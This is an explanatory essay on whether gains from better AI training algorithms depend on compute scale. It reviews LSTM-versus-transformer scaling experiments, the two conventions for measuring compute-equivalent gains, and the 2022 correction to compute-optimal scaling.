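# Scale-dependent algorithmic progress in AI and the race for compute

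## How algorithmic progress is measured and when a gain depends on scale

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall, over time, in the amount of computation, or "compute", that developers need to train a model to a given level of ability. Researchers achieve it by finding better network designs and training procedures. Capabilities also rise when companies use more compute, by buying more chips and running them for longer. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives this two-part account, which is the usual one.

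Forecasters commonly multiply growth in training compute by gains in algorithmic efficiency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines compute growth of four to five times a year with an efficiency gain of about three times a year, for a joint rate above ten. Similarly, GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-2, and four years of better algorithms add a further factor of about 80. Multiplying these figures is fine even if part of the factor of 80 exists only because training runs grew 10,000 times larger. But in that case, better algorithms would have gained OpenAI less than a factor of 80 if it had kept training models with GPT-2's budget, and a forecast that slows compute growth while leaving algorithmic progress unchanged will overstate future progress.

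The two possibilities are hard to tell apart using historical data, because compute and algorithms improved over the same years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, acknowledged this when it summarised Anson Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of 231 language models. Understanding what evidence could separate the two first requires knowing the units of measurement.

### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

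A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP in the run that produces a model. A standard approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

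During pretraining, the long early stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token by assigning a probability to every possible one. Pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions. Lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes comparing developers by perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss describes only the pretrained model and doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. Loss is therefore a narrow measure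 of ability, but most of the careful work on scale uses it because it falls along smooth curves.

A scaling law is a formula for such a curve. In its simplest form it gives the loss L of a well-tuned model as a function of training compute C:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) sets E at 1.9 for the web text in its experiments and lists fits by other groups that range from 1.68 to 2.01. The rest of the loss, a·C^(−α), shrinks as compute grows, at a rate set by the exponent α. A hundredfold increase in compute cuts this reducible part by about a fifth if α = 0.05 and by more than a third if α = 0.10.

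Much of the evidence on whether algorithms change these curves comes from comparing two network designs. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), which was standard in language modelling before 2017, processes text one token at a time, carrying a running memory forward. The transformer, which replaced it, relates all the tokens to one another at once using an operation called self-attention. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* why this might matter more in large runs. Parallel processing makes good use of a lot of hardware, but self-attention adds an overhead that grows with the square of the text's length, and in a small run the benefit may not outweigh that overhead.

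### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

How large an improvement is a drop in loss from 2.6 to 2.5, and how does it compare with five more points on a mathematics test? Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed to convert all such improvements into compute. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C by the old method and record its performance.
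2. Train a model with the same C by the new method and record its (better) performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach that better performance.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

If the new method reaches a loss of 2.5 with 10^22 FLOP and the old one needs 3 × 10^22, the gain is a factor of 3. Both methods must be tuned as well as possible, so that each budget is the smallest that reaches that loss. Otherwise the ratio partly reflects poor tuning of the old method.

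Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain over a fixed older algorithm, called the reference algorithm. The 10^22 FLOP run in the example has an effective compute of 3 × 10^22 FLOP. In an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, better software shifts the curve of capability against compute to the left, which has the same effect as giving the developer more compute.

Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithm" broadly to cover everything except compute, including the architecture, the optimiser and the choice of how to split a training budget between a bigger model and more text. Better training text is often counted too, which is one reason the Epoch AI essay uses the term "software progress" instead. Some valuable work barely registers when gains are measured in FLOP. FlashAttention, a way of organising the transformer's calculations on a chip, saves time and energy without changing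 the FLOP count, so its measured gain is a factor of about one, which means almost no improvement.

Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that the main achievement of research on model design was to make very large runs possible. It did this by removing failures such as exploding gradients, in which the corrections applied during training grow out of control. If the old method breaks down or levels off before it can match the new one, then no C′ exists and the gain has no finite value. This could equally be called an infinite gain from algorithms or the removal of a limit on spending, which blurs the line between the two supposed causes.

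### When the gain changes with compute

The ratio C′/C may vary with C. Davidson and colleagues observed that asking a model to reason step by step typically helps larger models more, but they didn't quantify the effect. They took each technique's gain at the scale of the study that introduced it. Gundlach and colleagues replaced the single number with a function of compute.

The function follows from two scaling laws. Let the old method's loss above the floor be a·C^(−α) and the new method's b·C^(−β). The floor is the same for both, because it belongs to the text. Take a new model with training compute C. The old method matches it at the compute C′ for which

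a·C′^(−α) = b·C^(−β)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives

**gain at the new model's compute = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)**

This is the convention of Davidson and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues begin from the other end, with an old model of training compute C, and look for the budget C″ at which the new method ties with it. Now b·C″^(−β) = a·C^(−α), and dividing C by C″ gives

**gain at the old model's compute = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)**

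If α = β, both expressions reduce to the constant (a/b)^(1/α), so the gain is scale-invariant. If β is larger than α, both expressions grow with C, so the gain is scale-dependent.

On a graph with the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of loss above the floor on the vertical axis, each method is a straight line with slope −α or −β. The horizontal distance between the lines at a given loss is the logarithm of the gain. This distance is constant if the lines are parallel and grows with compute if they diverge. Diverging lines cross when extended back to lower compute, and below the crossing the new method is worse than the old one. A wrong guess about the floor would bend the lines, though Gundlach and colleagues tried floors from 1.6 to 2.2 and found that their exponents changed relatively little.

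A toy case shows how much the measured gain can depend on whether it is calculated at the new model's compute or the old model's. Let α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, and suppose the two methods perform equally at some compute C0. Then a/b = C0^(−0.05), and the formulas for the gain simplify to C/C0 at the new model's compute and √(C/C0) at the old model's.

| Training compute | Gain at the new model's compute | Gain at the old model's compute |
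|---|---|---|
| C0 / 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| C0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 × C0 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 100 × C0 | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 × C0 | 10,000 | 100 |

In the row for 100 × C0, a model trained with the new method has 37% less reducible loss than it would have at C0. The old method improves half as fast in logarithmic terms, so it needs 10,000 × C0 to achieve the same reduction, a hundred times as much compute. With a budget of 100 × C0, the old method cuts reducible loss by only 21%, which the new method can do with 10 × C0. The gain is therefore 100 if it is measured by the extra compute the old method needs to match the new model, and 10 if it is measured by the reduction in compute when the new method matches the old model. Both figures are correct, so a reader who compares gains from different papers has to check which convention each paper used.

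The toy case uses exponents that give round numbers. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. With those values, a hundredfold rise in compute would multiply the gain by about 6 or 3.6, depending on the convention.

Suppose a developer adopts the new method at C0 and then raises its budget a hundredfold. Its effective compute, measured against the old method, goes from C0 to 10,000 × C0. The usual accounting attributes a factor of 100 to compute and another factor of 100 to algorithms, even though the developer changed only its budget after adopting the method.

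The same developer made no algorithmic progress when measured against the new method itself. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers that use mixture-of-experts, which activates only part of the network for each token. They assume a constant twofold gain over ordinary transformers and let training compute rise every year. The gain over the LSTM then grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary transformers stays the same. When gains depend on scale, a rate of algorithmic progress is therefore close to meaningless without a named reference algorithm.

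The size of this distortion depends on how much compute rose between the two things being compared. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, a gain of roughly 3. But if the company ran its 2026 algorithms on only 10^25 FLOP, the older ones could match the result with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5. The larger run accounts for the difference between 3 and 2.5, which is small because compute only tripled. Davidson guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, which would keep the inflation small in their own figures. That is a fair point about internal estimates, but it applies much less to published estimates that use a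 single baseline from over a decade earlier, because compute rose by many orders of magnitude in that time.

### The direct effect and the research effect

So far, the algorithms have been fixed and only the size of the training run has varied. The **direct effect** is the increase in gain from algorithms developers already know when training runs get larger. Compute could also increase algorithmic progress through research. Developers use part of their compute, called experiment compute, to test ideas rather than to train released models or serve users. The **research effect** is the additional improvements that more experiment compute lets them find or confirm.

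An advance may help only at large scale without needing much compute to discover, and the reverse is also possible. Someone using a modest machine might develop an architecture that helps only in very large training runs. Sanderson and colleagues allow for this. They call an advance compute-dependent based on the scale at which its benefits appear, and they note that researchers may often first identify such advances in small experiments. Conversely, a change to the optimiser might have a scale-invariant gain, saving the same 10% at every scale, yet require a thousand trial runs and a lot of compute to discover.

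In practice the two are likely to reinforce each other. A team that tried the toy method at C0/100 would measure a gain far below one and would probably drop the idea. Teams also make the opposite error. The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Bigger tests catch both kinds of error. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that they might also demand less skill, because when the true gain at some scale is very large, even a clumsy version of the new method beats a carefully tuned baseline.

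The two effects require different evidence. To establish the direct effect, researchers have to train old and new methods over a wide range of compute and see whether their loss curves diverge. To establish the research effect, they have to find out how much compute was used to discover past improvements and whether progress slows when experiment compute runs short. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes the research effect in its forecasting model. In the model, investment in compute spills over into algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress. Loss curves can't show how strong that spillover is, because they measure how much a method helps someone who already has it.

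## Training experiments comparing transformers with older networks

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with different amounts of compute. They wanted to explain why most known improvements look modest when tested one at a time, even though estimates in Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) imply that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They conclude that most of the gain they can explain came from the move from LSTMs to transformers and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Both changes became more valuable as training runs grew.

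Gundlach and colleagues' numbers have changed between versions, and commentators still quote the old ones. The current version reconstructs a gain of 3,360× by 2023, at a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gives 6,930×. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, attributes 91% of the gain to the two changes, but that share applies to the larger budgets of 2025 (2 × 10^23 FLOP). The totals above 20,000× in Epoch AI's essay and Forethought's notes also come from an earlier version and refer to budgets of about that size.

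### How the experiments worked

The team trained three kinds of network. The "modern" transformer has the components that were standard by 2023. The "retro" transformer has the same overall structure, but four of its components are close to the original 2017 design. The third network is a single-layer LSTM whose settings mostly follow a 2017 study of LSTM training by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom. The team also calculated, but did not train, a fourth configuration called the "Kaplan" transformer, which is the retro transformer with the balance between model size and data that OpenAI researchers recommended in 2020.

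The models were tiny by current standards, with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters. All were trained on C4, a large collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens. Each scaling run used 40 tokens per parameter. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

The team tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, separately for each kind of network. They tried eight values at each of 11 network widths in short runs, then fitted a curve to choose the rate for every model size.

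### Small gains from single components

In a separate set of tests, the team took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler alternative. They compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant achieved.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU (the function applied inside each layer) | 1.17 |
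| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| Normalising signals before each layer's main operation instead of after | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm (a simpler way to normalise) | 1.09 |
| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the optimiser | 1.67 |

The changes that separate the retro transformer from the modern one gave a combined gain of 1.33×, compared with the 3.55× predicted by the usual assumption that individual gains multiply. With the switch from the LSTM included, the measured gain was 7.9× and the predicted gain was 21.7×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might do worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much progress in engines contributed.

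The exact size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted across many model sizes, but single training runs give 2.7× and 5.9×. With the single-run figures, the shortfall is modest for the transformer's components (2.7× against 3.55×) but still large for the whole path from the LSTM.

Even with generous allowances for what the team didn't test, the gains for small models fall far short of 22,000×. Published estimates are about 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by 7.9, these give about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

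Components that help little in a model of 3.6 million parameters could help much more in a larger one. Patel and Han partly tested this by comparing complete published recipes for transformers, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on benchmarks instead of loss. With the training text held fixed, six years of changes to the model recipe gave a 3.7× gain. They caution that some changes may matter only with more compute or longer texts, and that their limited tuning adds uncertainty. Still, the gain stayed below 10× in runs far larger than those in the component tests.

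### The LSTM and transformer curves diverge

The scaling runs produced a different result. For each network, the team fitted a curve of the form L = 1.9 + a·C^(−α) to the best loss at each level of compute:

| Network | Exponent α | Coefficient a |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The two transformers' loss curves are nearly parallel. If the small difference in their exponents is real, the modern design's advantage grows to only about 2× by 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The LSTM's loss falls much more slowly as compute increases. Extrapolated to less compute, its line crosses the modern transformer's at about 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice.

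The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM is 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a second, lower threshold. The 29× figure involves some extrapolation. On the fitted curves, it occurs at a loss of roughly 4.4, which an LSTM would need close to 10^18 FLOP to reach. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so its run used about 10^17 FLOP.

These results support a scale-dependent gain within the range of the experiments. The exponents for the LSTM and the retro transformer differ by 0.022, well above the statistical errors of at most 0.001. The size of the gain at the budgets companies use is harder to estimate.

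### Extending the curves to 2023 budgets

The fitted values give the retro transformer's gain over the LSTM at any budget, under either of the two conventions:

| Training compute | Gain if the transformer has this budget | Gain if the LSTM has this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP | 29 | 13 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 130 | 40 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 1,400 | 230 |

In their reconstruction, Gundlach and colleagues multiply three factors at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The move from the LSTM to the Kaplan transformer contributes 352×, the 2022 correction 3.7×, and innovations with a constant gain 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, the first two factors, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%.

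Multiplying 352 by 3.7 gives about 1,300, close to the 1,400 in the table. The total therefore describes how much more compute the old methods would need to match a 2023 transformer, even though the paper's formal definition of the gain starts from the old model's budget. If someone had instead planned to spend 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP on an LSTM, switching to the newer methods would have cut the compute needed by about 600× (230 × 2.6), less than a fifth of the headline figure.

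The two calculations also extrapolate different distances beyond the data. One estimates the compute an LSTM would need to match the retro transformer at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The answer is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run in the study. The other starts from an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is five orders of magnitude more than that run, and finds that a transformer would need less than 10^20 FLOP to match it.

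Small errors in the exponents greatly change results extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, equivalent to changing the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to about 0.060 or 0.074. When they kept the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed at its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, a factor of 74. When they changed the exponent but not the coefficient, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million. The narrower range is the fairer test, because changing only the exponent makes the curve miss the losses the team measured. The figures that start from the LSTM's budget are more stable. With the same change in exponent and the same fixed loss, the 230× figure ranges from roughly 80× to 670×.

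An error of this size is plausible, since the exponents depend on tuning, data and statistical noise. For transformers alone, one replication found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106, while DeepMind's original 2022 study found 0.154 using different text and a different tokenizer. Training every network on the same text removes some of this variation from the comparison, but it can't show that the lines stay straight beyond the range of the experiments. Epoch AI's main objection in its essay is that they might not, because the degree of scale dependence might itself change with scale.

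Sanderson and colleagues used published machine translation results from the original 2017 transformer experiments as a rough check at intermediate budgets. The smaller transformer, trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, did at least as well as an older system that took 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of over 20×. The larger one, trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, performed about as well as a combination of older convolutional networks that took 1.2 × 10^21, a gain of around 50×. At the same transformer budgets, the fitted curves give gains of about 90× and 175×. The older systems weren't plain LSTMs and the task was different, so the two sets of figures needn't match. Both show a larger gain at the larger budget, though, and the translation results suggest that the transformer's advantage over the best alternatives of its time was smaller than its advantage over a simple LSTM.

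Reproducing the 22,000× estimate would in any case be weak support for the extrapolation, because other innovations must also have contributed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post by a self-described non-expert, points out that an earlier version of the reconstruction explained the whole estimate while leaving out, for example, the methods that let models handle long texts. The current total leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisation, a long tail of smaller innovations or errors in their exponents could account for it.

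The calculation is much less speculative for small compute budgets such as 10^16 FLOP, which is inside the range of the experiments. At that scale, total algorithmic progress could be as little as 20×. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this is less than the 32× hardware improvement expected from Moore's law over ten years.

### Was the LSTM a fair baseline?

The LSTM's exponent determines most of the result, so it matters whether a better LSTM would have scaled better. The team made several reasonable checks. A two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one at every size they tried, and its loss fell more slowly with compute. They also tested dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and which the 2017 study had recommended. Dropout raised the loss of a small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5, so they left it out.

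Other choices may have held the LSTM back. It was scaled up only in width, while the transformers were also made deeper. A second layer may not help a model with a few million parameters, but the best design for an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP may be different. The training procedure also let the LSTM learn from its errors across only 32 tokens at a time, whereas the transformer learned from the full 128. However, the LSTM baseline benefited from the AdamW optimiser and a recent learning-rate schedule, neither of which was standard in 2012. A true 2012 training procedure would probably have done worse, making the measured gain larger.

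Sequences of 128 tokens are also far shorter than those in current training, which could affect the comparison in either direction. Longer texts give self-attention more distant words to draw on, but they also increase the compute it needs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that the familiar scaling curves still appear with two-layer transformers and sequences of only 100 tokens. However, its compute exponent is about 0.21, more than twice the value for Gundlach and colleagues' transformers, so exponents from one set-up are a poor guide to those from another.

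Research on optimisers shows how tuning can change such a comparison. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same learning rate for every parameter, while Adam adjusts the step for each one. Researchers long thought that SGD was inherently worse for training transformers, but Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto reported in 2025 that the difference becomes very small with the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues followed their recommendations and measured a gap of 1.67× between SGD and AdamW, with little difference in the exponents, although the SGD runs were less stable.

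This makes the choice of optimiser look like a scale-invariant gain. The choice may have mattered more in practice, because the team found it nearly impossible to scale SGD training beyond 128 sequences per step. Developers spread large runs over many chips by processing many sequences at once, so this limit could rule out SGD even if it needs few extra FLOP. The episode also shows that years of tuning can close most of an apparent gap. Few researchers have put comparable effort into scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that extensive tuning might improve the LSTMs' exponent.

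The strongest evidence that recurrent networks can do better comes from much larger models. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) found a way to train LSTM-like networks on all positions in a text at once, up to 665 times faster than processing them in order. They trained several architectures with up to seven billion parameters, matching the amount of text to model size. At the largest size, their LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16, slightly better than the transformer's 9.55.

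At about 20 tokens per parameter, those runs took roughly 5 × 10^21 FLOP, close to the budget in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. Their fitted curves imply that a plain LSTM at that budget would have a perplexity about 75% higher than a modern transformer's, but Danieli and colleagues' LSTM had a perplexity 4% lower than the transformer's.

The two results are compatible because the networks have almost nothing in common except the recurrent memory. Danieli and colleagues simplified the LSTM's internal connections so it could run in parallel. They then replaced the self-attention in a modern transformer with this simplified LSTM, kept the surrounding layers, and added components from Mamba, another recent architecture. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) likewise finds that a redesigned LSTM outperforms transformers at the same training compute.

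These studies weaken the idea that self-attention itself caused the steeper curve. Much of the improvement may come from the layers around it, or from making networks deeper without making them unstable. This matters less for the history of algorithmic progress, since developers in 2012 had none of these components and adopted most of them along with the transformer. The 1,400× figure therefore compares two complete recipes and doesn't measure the contribution of a single invention.

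### Other studies of architecture and scale

Earlier experiments disagree about whether architecture changes the slope of a scaling law. Droppo and Elibol compared LSTMs and transformers on speech in 2021 and, according to Sanderson and colleagues, found that LSTMs were more efficient at small scale. This fits the crossing at 10^13 FLOP in the text experiments. If transformers overtake LSTMs as models grow, their advantage can't be constant. Tay and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 after comparing ten architectures and finding that the best choice changed with model size.

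Hestness and colleagues, however, found in 2017 that better architectures lowered error without changing how fast it fell as training data grew. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern for machine translation in 2022. Taken at face value, these results suggest that most gains are scale-invariant, which is consistent with the nearly parallel curves of the retro and modern transformers.

The studies that measured how loss falls with more data conflict less with the LSTM result than they first seem to, because Gundlach and colleagues measured how loss falls with more compute. Extra compute allows larger models as well as more data. In the standard formula, if loss falls with model size at exponent p and with data at exponent q, it falls with compute at exponent pq/(p + q). The two-layer transformers in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* have p = 0.51 and q = 0.35, which gives a compute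 exponent of 0.21. An architecture with the same data exponent but a p of only 0.30 would have a compute exponent of 0.16, and a study that varied only the data would not detect the difference.

### Sorting innovations by their dependence on compute

Sanderson and colleagues asked more broadly which well-known innovations help at any scale and which need a lot of compute. From published results, they classed the transformer, mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent. Sparse attention reduces computation by relating each token to only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. They classed rotary position encoding, layer normalisation and FlashAttention as compute-independent.

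The team's estimates from the literature mostly show larger gains for compute-dependent advances: 20–50× for the transformer and 4.8–7× for sparse attention, compared with about 1.7× each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, suggests in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances may account for around 99% of the cumulative gain.

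The innovations aren't always sorted by the same quantity. Multi-query attention saves almost no training compute, and it is classed as compute-dependent mainly because its memory savings matter more when companies serve large models to users. Josephson also explains that the team took an innovation's presence in only the largest models as a sign of compute dependence. This is weaker evidence than a scaling curve, because developers can have other reasons for using a technique only in large models, such as the engineering effort it takes.

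The team then tested several of these innovations on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps it needed to match the baseline:

| Innovation | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
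| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three compute-independent innovations | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues think this confirms their categories. The compute-dependent methods hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one, while the compute-independent methods helped both. But the combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model only doubled in size, and by the team's definition it should be similar at both sizes. If the decline continued, these methods would save little compute in large models, and the gap between the two groups of methods would be even wider than the team claims.

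The experiment is too small to settle this. It covers only two model sizes, and every run stopped long before the roughly 600,000 steps of full training, so the changes between columns may reflect how far each model had got in training. The results for sparse attention also conflict. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the baseline. By the team's method, that should give a gain above 1, but the reported gain is 0.96. If the recorded losses are correct, sparse attention went from harmful to helpful as the model grew, which would be stronger evidence of scale dependence than the reported gain.

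## The 2022 correction to how models are scaled

The 3.7× gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the 2022 correction came from better advice on how to divide a training budget, with no change to the network. Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the size of the model has to halve the amount of training text. A model that is too small can't capture all the patterns in the text, while one that is too large uses up the budget before it has learned much of what it could. The lowest loss lies somewhere in between, and developers need a rule for finding it because they can usually afford only one run at full size.

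### Two rules

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while the best amount of text grew only as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Researchers at the time usually trained models until they had almost stopped improving, but the team estimated that a larger model stopped early could reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

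*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) re-estimated how to divide compute between model size and training text, using over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. Its three methods found that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46. Model size and the amount of training text should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 for ten times the compute. At the budgets of the time, this meant about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

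DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser and a more precise stored copy of its parameters. Those two changes alone clearly helped a model with 680 million parameters. The team avoided this problem in a smaller test at 10^21 FLOP, where they trained two models with the same settings. One followed the 2020 rule and had 4.74 billion parameters, and the other followed their own rule and had 2.80 billion. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

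### Why the first rule was wrong

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and then corrected its procedure one step at a time. They used two datasets and models with 5 to 901 million parameters.

| Procedure | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 procedure | 0.84–0.86 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.70–0.71 |
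| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimiser instead of using decay | 0.50–0.52 |

The series starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw data gave an exponent of 0.88, which they lowered by correcting for batch size (the amount of text processed per training step).

The largest error was that Kaplan and colleagues did not count the layers that convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers. In Porian and colleagues' models, leaving out the final layer understated compute by about 10% for the largest model and 90% for the smallest. Suppose, for example, that the best model size really grows tenfold when compute grows a hundredfold, an exponent of 0.5. If model size and compute are both counted as ten times too low at the bottom of the range and correctly at the top, model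 size seems to grow a hundredfold and compute a thousandfold, which gives an exponent of 0.67.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed that this error could produce almost all of the published discrepancy. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula, left out the same parameters and simulated models in the 2020 size range, which gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained models with fewer than five million parameters and got an exponent of 0.74 when they left those parameters out and 0.49 when they counted all parameters.

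The warmup error also affected small models most. During warmup, developers gradually raise the learning rate to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the best total training length for some small models. Those models needed extra text to get past the warmup. This need disappeared as budgets grew, so it looked as if larger budgets required little additional text.

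Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed a different part of the procedure, the schedule for lowering the learning rate later in training. Porian and colleagues found that the schedule made little difference, and they recovered the 2022 rule without lowering the learning rate at all.

All three errors matter less in larger models, so bigger experiments would probably have exposed them, though a lot of compute wasn't strictly necessary. Porian and colleagues had the advantage of knowing which answer to look for, but none of their scaling runs exceeded 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and one corrected experiment, including the tuning, took less than a thousandth of the compute used for Chinchilla.

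### What the error cost

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost by assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss is correct:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little text. Under the 2020 rule, N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27. Putting these into the formula gives the loss above the floor:

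L − 1.69 = 28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756

With the best allocation, a developer could reach the same loss L with 5.4 × 10^19/(L − 1.69)^6.512 FLOP. Dividing the original budget C by this amount gives the compute-equivalent gain from switching rules:

**gain = 1.85 × 10^(−20) · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512**

For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the two terms in the brackets are 0.093 and 0.433. Most of the avoidable loss therefore comes from training on too little text. The best allocation reaches the same total, 0.526, with 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a gain of 3.7×.

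| Training compute | 2020 rule: parameters, tokens | Best allocation: parameters, tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 0.27 billion, 6.2 billion | 0.23 billion, 7.3 billion | 1.0 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.4 billion, 12 billion | 0.64 billion, 26 billion | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 50 billion, 43 billion | 5.8 billion, 370 billion | 3.7 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 220 billion, 75 billion | 15 billion, 1.1 trillion | 7.3 |
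| 10^25 FLOP | 6.4 trillion, 260 billion | 120 billion, 14 trillion | 46 |

Gundlach and colleagues also give a simpler approximation for budgets of roughly 10^23 FLOP and above, which ignores the loss from model size. At 10^23 FLOP it gives a gain of only 3.0, less than half the correct value, because raising the sum to the power 6.5 magnifies the effect of omitting even a small term.

These gains are measured from the compute budget of a developer who follows the old rule. If we start instead from a well-allocated model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gain is about 7×, because a developer following the old rule would need about 9 × 10^22 FLOP to match it.

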